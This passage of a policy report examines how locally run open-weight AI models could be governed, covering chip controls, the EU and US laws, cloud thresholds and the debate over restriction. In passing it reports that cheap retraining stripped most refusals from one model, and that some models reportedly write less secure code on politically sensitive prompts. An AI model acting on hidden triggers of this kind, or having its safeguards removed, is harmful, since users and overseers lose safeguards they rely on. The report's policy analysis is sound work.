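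| Users | Criminal law | Applies directly, if someone discovers the offence |

### Chips

The United States restricts exports of powerful chips to China and some other countries. Under rules from October 2023, it judges a chip mainly by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip not designed or marketed for datacenters comes under the controls only if it scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 5,280. Nvidia therefore made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores just below the limit.

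For one person running a language model, the slower card is nearly as good. Both cards have 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,008 GB per second, so either could generate up to 63 tokens per second with the 16 GB model from the earlier examples. The score doesn't include memory bandwidth. Apple's computers score far below 4,800, even though some can hold much larger models than the RTX 4090.

These rules control where a chip can go but not how its owner uses it. Someone in the United States or Europe can buy a gaming card without a licence and run any model that fits in its memory.

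#### Monitoring built into chips

Some researchers want chips to monitor or limit their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to govern AI through hardware and lists eight as usable now in at least one form. These include cloud billing records, measurements of a building's power use, physical inspections and export controls. None would reveal much about a model running at home. Billing records cover only rented chips, and a Mac Studio drawing 145 W would not stand out on a household's electricity meter.

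A chip that counted its own calculations could extend regulation to home computers, but nobody has built a working prototype. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, for a total of up to 400 million, or about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Each block would stop working when its licence ran out, so the owner would have to keep renewing the licences.

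Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in 2026, they would become widespread between 2031 and 2034. Older chips would still run models without monitoring.

A counter would also say little about inference. The EU's main threshold for regulating a model is 10^25 operations, which refers to training. The Mac Studio in the earlier example, generating 26 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model, would need this long to perform as many:

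10^25 ÷ (2 × 32 billion × 26) ≈ 6 × 10^12 seconds ≈ 190,000 years

According to research that Ansari cites, a limit low enough to affect home users would also disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. A fraudulent email and an honest letter of equal length would count about the same toward the limit. Ansari adds that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

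Location checks are closer to being practical. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a location-checking system like this would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. It could help governments find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show what a chip was doing.

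### Cloud companies

In 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models. The department proposed rules in January 2024, but they never took effect, and President Trump revoked the order a year later. Because no cloud company ever had to check identities under these rules, the order is a weak precedent for identity checks, though Ansari treats it as a working one.

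Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold. The companies wouldn't have to read any data. But customers could stay under the threshold by dividing their work among several companies. Such thresholds are also meant for large training runs. Biden's order covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A server with eight B200s performs about 7 × 10^16 at 4 bits, less than a thousandth of that, yet it can run GLM-5.3, the model that wrote working Firefox exploits.

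### Developers

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the enforcement date for these rules.

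Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk or, under the European Commission's guidelines, models whose licence requires large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

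Most models that fit on a personal device probably fall below the threshold. By the training formula used earlier, a dense model with 32 billion parameters would reach the threshold after this many tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 32 billion) ≈ 52 trillion tokens

Mixture-of-experts models can stay below the threshold at much larger sizes, because only their active parameters count toward training compute. A model with GLM-5.3's 39 billion active parameters would reach the threshold only after training on about 43 trillion tokens, despite having 743 billion parameters in total. For comparison, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training by trial and error also adds to the compute total. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

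Distillation is another way around the threshold. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large model above it, never release that model, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10^26 because training runs keep growing, a change that would leave even more open-weight models below it.

The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The retraining that restored biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% of the original computing.

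#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties and must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

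Neither law requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. The reporting rules also do little about offline misuse, because the developer is unlikely to discover it.

#### US controls on models

In January 2025, the Biden administration published an export rule that covered model weights as well as chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but excluded open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

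The June 2026 order that blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a letter to Anthropic imposing a licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and notes that it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes.

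An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends its model a prompt and gets a reply. When a model runs offline, there is no such exchange to regulate. US export rules generally exclude software and information that anyone can obtain, and *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

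A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Such an order could stop a hosted model within hours. It could also stop companies from offering a model for download, but private copies would keep running.

China may have more influence over what local users can run, because its companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Cheung and Wang describe an emerging system in which developers could freely release models with basic abilities, the government would review frontier models for security, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.

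### Download sites

A download site can remove a model quickly, and some have done so under commercial pressure. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Laws against supplying illegal material can also apply to these sites, but no US law requires a site to test language models for dangerous abilities before offering them.

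American politicians have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to a September 2026 essay in Lawfare. Such liability could drive the models off American sites, but Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, and people can share files directly. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone leaked them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central site to close. Meta sent removal requests, but copies kept spreading.

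### Users

Criminal law applies to local users as it does to everyone else, so fraud is illegal whichever model wrote the message. Some newer offences also cover the tools themselves. The UK's Crime and Policing legislation, introduced in 2025, creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Police could therefore charge someone for having such a model on a laptop, even if they found no images.

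US law may not go as far. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed one charge in the Wisconsin case described earlier, ruling that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene images at home if they don't show real children. The charges for producing images and sending them to a minor remained, and the government appealed the dismissal.

Punishing harmful uses doesn't restrict lawful users, but it leaves most of the work to the police. Ball (2025) imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The police would have to deal with each case, and the developer might have no duty to prevent the next one.

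### The US position at the end of 2026

The main American dispute concerns Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, a model from Moonshot matched top American systems, and the White House accused the company of improperly training on the output of American models. The Treasury then threatened sanctions. Nvidia organised a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models, and over 200 companies and organisations eventually signed it.

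*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined the letter a few days late and that Anthropic did not join. These positions fit the companies' interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and hasn't published any weights.

#### The House report

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Its first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is "hard to track". A company can download the weights without signing a contract or paying the developer.

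Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes in detail the three companies that the committees studied. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American providers' servers, where an assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

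None of these examples involves a person running a model on a laptop, but they show how hard it would be to track one, since Congress needed document requests and briefings to find out which models three well-known companies were running. The report also finds that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site over the past year. Their share of use may differ, because one company may download a model many times while another serves millions of people from one copy.

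Under the heading "Know What Is Running", the committees recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The government could enforce such rules on contractors, who have to answer its questions, but the rules wouldn't reveal what people run at home.

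#### Promotion or prohibition

The committees also want a programme to build American open-weight models. The investigation considered whether American businesses have to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, 2026, *Joint Investigation Report*). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

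Two analyses in Lawfare consider whether restrictions could work. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can help only at the right points in the supply chain. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could carry it out and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology.

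Whether a ban on a model can be enforced depends on whom it covers. A government could stop large companies from hosting the model, because it knows who they are and can fine them. It could also make federal contractors declare which models they use. But stopping private use would mean searching people's computers for files that anyone can rename or alter. An essay in Just Security adds that export controls requiring developers to check every downloader's identity would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

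The US Constitution may also limit a ban. Mark and Scher (2025) think in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights as speech, but that restricting their release would still be a "prior restraint", a government block on publication that courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

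### The argument over restriction

#### Nobody can undo a release

Nobody can recall published weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, and both sides accept this. The House report estimates that $4,400 of retraining cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Developers can delay publication but can't undo it, which is a good reason for caution when the possible harm is very large.

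Opponents reply that caution in one country achieves little if developers elsewhere publish similar models. Another essay in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed their added risks, but accepted that this could change with more capable models.

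Ball has since joined OpenAI and called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. This objection concerns the pace of AI development rather than misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* rejects it as a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

The objection about foreign competitors is strong against a ban in one country, but weaker against safety testing. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants mandatory tests for every model, whichever country it comes from. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban but argues against exempting open models from duties to reduce risk. A government could make companies test a model before they host it or sell products built on it. A foreign developer could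 still publish an untested model, but most businesses would have a reason to avoid it. Testing before release would also give defenders more time to prepare.

#### Monitoring requires a host

Supporters of restriction conclude that the most dangerous abilities should be available only through a host, because no company can monitor an offline model. Opponents can answer that hosts miss serious cases, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, and that most crimes involve other people who may notice them. For example, a bank can stop a suspicious payment, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce part of a dangerous virus, whichever model the customer used.

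Supporters of restriction can reply that these checks don't cover everything and may come too late. Cheap automation could also overwhelm them, as in Ball's example of 10,000 frauds in a day. The case for requiring a host is therefore strongest where a single successful attack could kill many people and no later check is reliable. It is weak for ordinary scam emails, since small models that can write them are already on millions of computers.

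#### Hosted AI concentrates power

If a few companies host nearly all AI, they can read many people's conversations and decide what the models will discuss. Governments can also act through these companies. Courts have ordered OpenAI to preserve and hand over chats, and a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide. Ansari cites warnings that governments could misuse tools such as chip registries and that established companies could use rules on computing to keep out competitors.

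Supporters of restricting local models could answer that private inference can hide conversations from the host, but the host could still refuse service. They could also propose a rule that covers only the most capable models. Ball warns that a fixed threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover ordinary models, including those of small firms that can't afford to comply.

Local models don't remove this concentration completely. Few companies can afford to train a strong model, and their training choices affect the model's answers on every machine that runs it. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Someone with a local copy of a model can test and retrain it, and the developer can't change that copy or switch it off, but most users lack the skill to find a hidden flaw.

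#### Hosted AI makes users dependent

A hosted model stops working for a customer when the network fails, the provider withdraws it or a government cuts off access. Fable 5's users lost it for nearly three weeks. A hospital abroad would have lost it because of a foreign government's decision that the hospital couldn't influence. The first Just Security essay on American open-weight development points out that most governments, universities and start-ups can't build frontier models and that many can't afford to rely entirely on expensive closed ones.

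Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries identify where they depend on others, use several suppliers and adopt technical standards that make switching easier. This is cheaper than owning everything and protects well against the failure of one company, but it doesn't help if the internet connection fails or if one government controls all the suppliers.

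A local copy solves those two problems, but it becomes outdated, and its owner depends on the developer for a better one. The House committees note that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. DoorDash told them that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Even so, an outdated local model that works is still useful in an emergency when better models can't be reached.

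#### Monitoring private chips would invade privacy

Ball accepts that chips could in principle check their own calculations for misuse. That would relieve open-weight developers of a task they can't carry out themselves. But Ball argues that these checks would put a security weakness into every advanced AI chip and might let the government watch everything people do with the chips. Chinese hackers broke into American phone networks at least partly through systems that the law required for police wiretaps.

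Ball also predicts that monitoring would push AI use into an underground market, because people can already run capable models on ordinary hardware. This is a guess, but there is some evidence for it. Ball notes that smugglers moved restricted chips into China after the export controls began. People who own older, unmonitored cards could avoid monitoring without smuggling.

Supporters of monitoring can point to designs that report only a total or prove that a chip followed a rule without revealing the user's data. Ansari concludes that every such design gives up some ability to check compliance in return for privacy. This trade-off looks unworkable for home computers because a chip that reports only totals can't distinguish misuse from ordinary use, and detecting misuse requires inspecting what people are doing.

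Ball's argument is convincing against monitoring private chips, but it doesn't apply to testing models before release or checking the identity of customers who rent large clusters, because neither requires access to anyone's computer.

### Servers run by hospitals, firms and towns

An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own server and give its staff or members accounts. A hospital, for example, could keep patients' records in the building, filter prompts, set usage limits and investigate misuse. Unlike an anonymous home user, it has managers, legal duties and an address that inspectors can visit. It could also run the model efficiently, since serving even eight conversations at once captures much of the saving from batching.

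Under this arrangement, no outside company receives the conversations and no foreign government can switch off the model, which answers two of the objections to hosted AI. But whoever runs the server still has power over its users. An employer may be more interested in a worker's questions than a distant AI company would be, and if a town runs a server for its residents, a government still controls it. Protected hardware could stop administrators from reading prompts, but it would also make misuse harder to investigate. A small IT department may also be worse than a large cloud company at keeping intruders out.

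Supporters of restriction argue that servers run by organisations solve only part of the problem. These servers make lawful use easier to supervise, but if a hospital can download a model's weights, a criminal can download them too.

A developer could instead give the weights only to approved organisations. This would limit who could use the model, but the first LLaMA leak shows how fragile it is. If 1,000 organisations each had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, at least one leak would be almost certain:

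1 − 0.995^1,000 ≈ 0.99

Encrypted weights that work only inside protected hardware would reduce the risk. Google already sells a similar product that lets customers run Gemini on servers in their own buildings, even without an internet connection. A hospital using it keeps its data and can work through a network failure, and Google doesn't have to publish the model. But the hospital still depends on Google for updates and licences, and customers with physical access to the hardware have more opportunity to attack it.

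Organisation-run servers suit hospitals, law firms and public bodies that have sensitive data and enough users to keep a machine busy. Ordinary open-weight models are good enough for most of this work, so these organisations don't need special access. If a model has a dangerous new ability, keeping its weights encrypted on approved servers would be safer than publishing them, at least until defenders have had time to prepare. Neither arrangement helps people who have no organisation to rely on, or who need privacy from their own.
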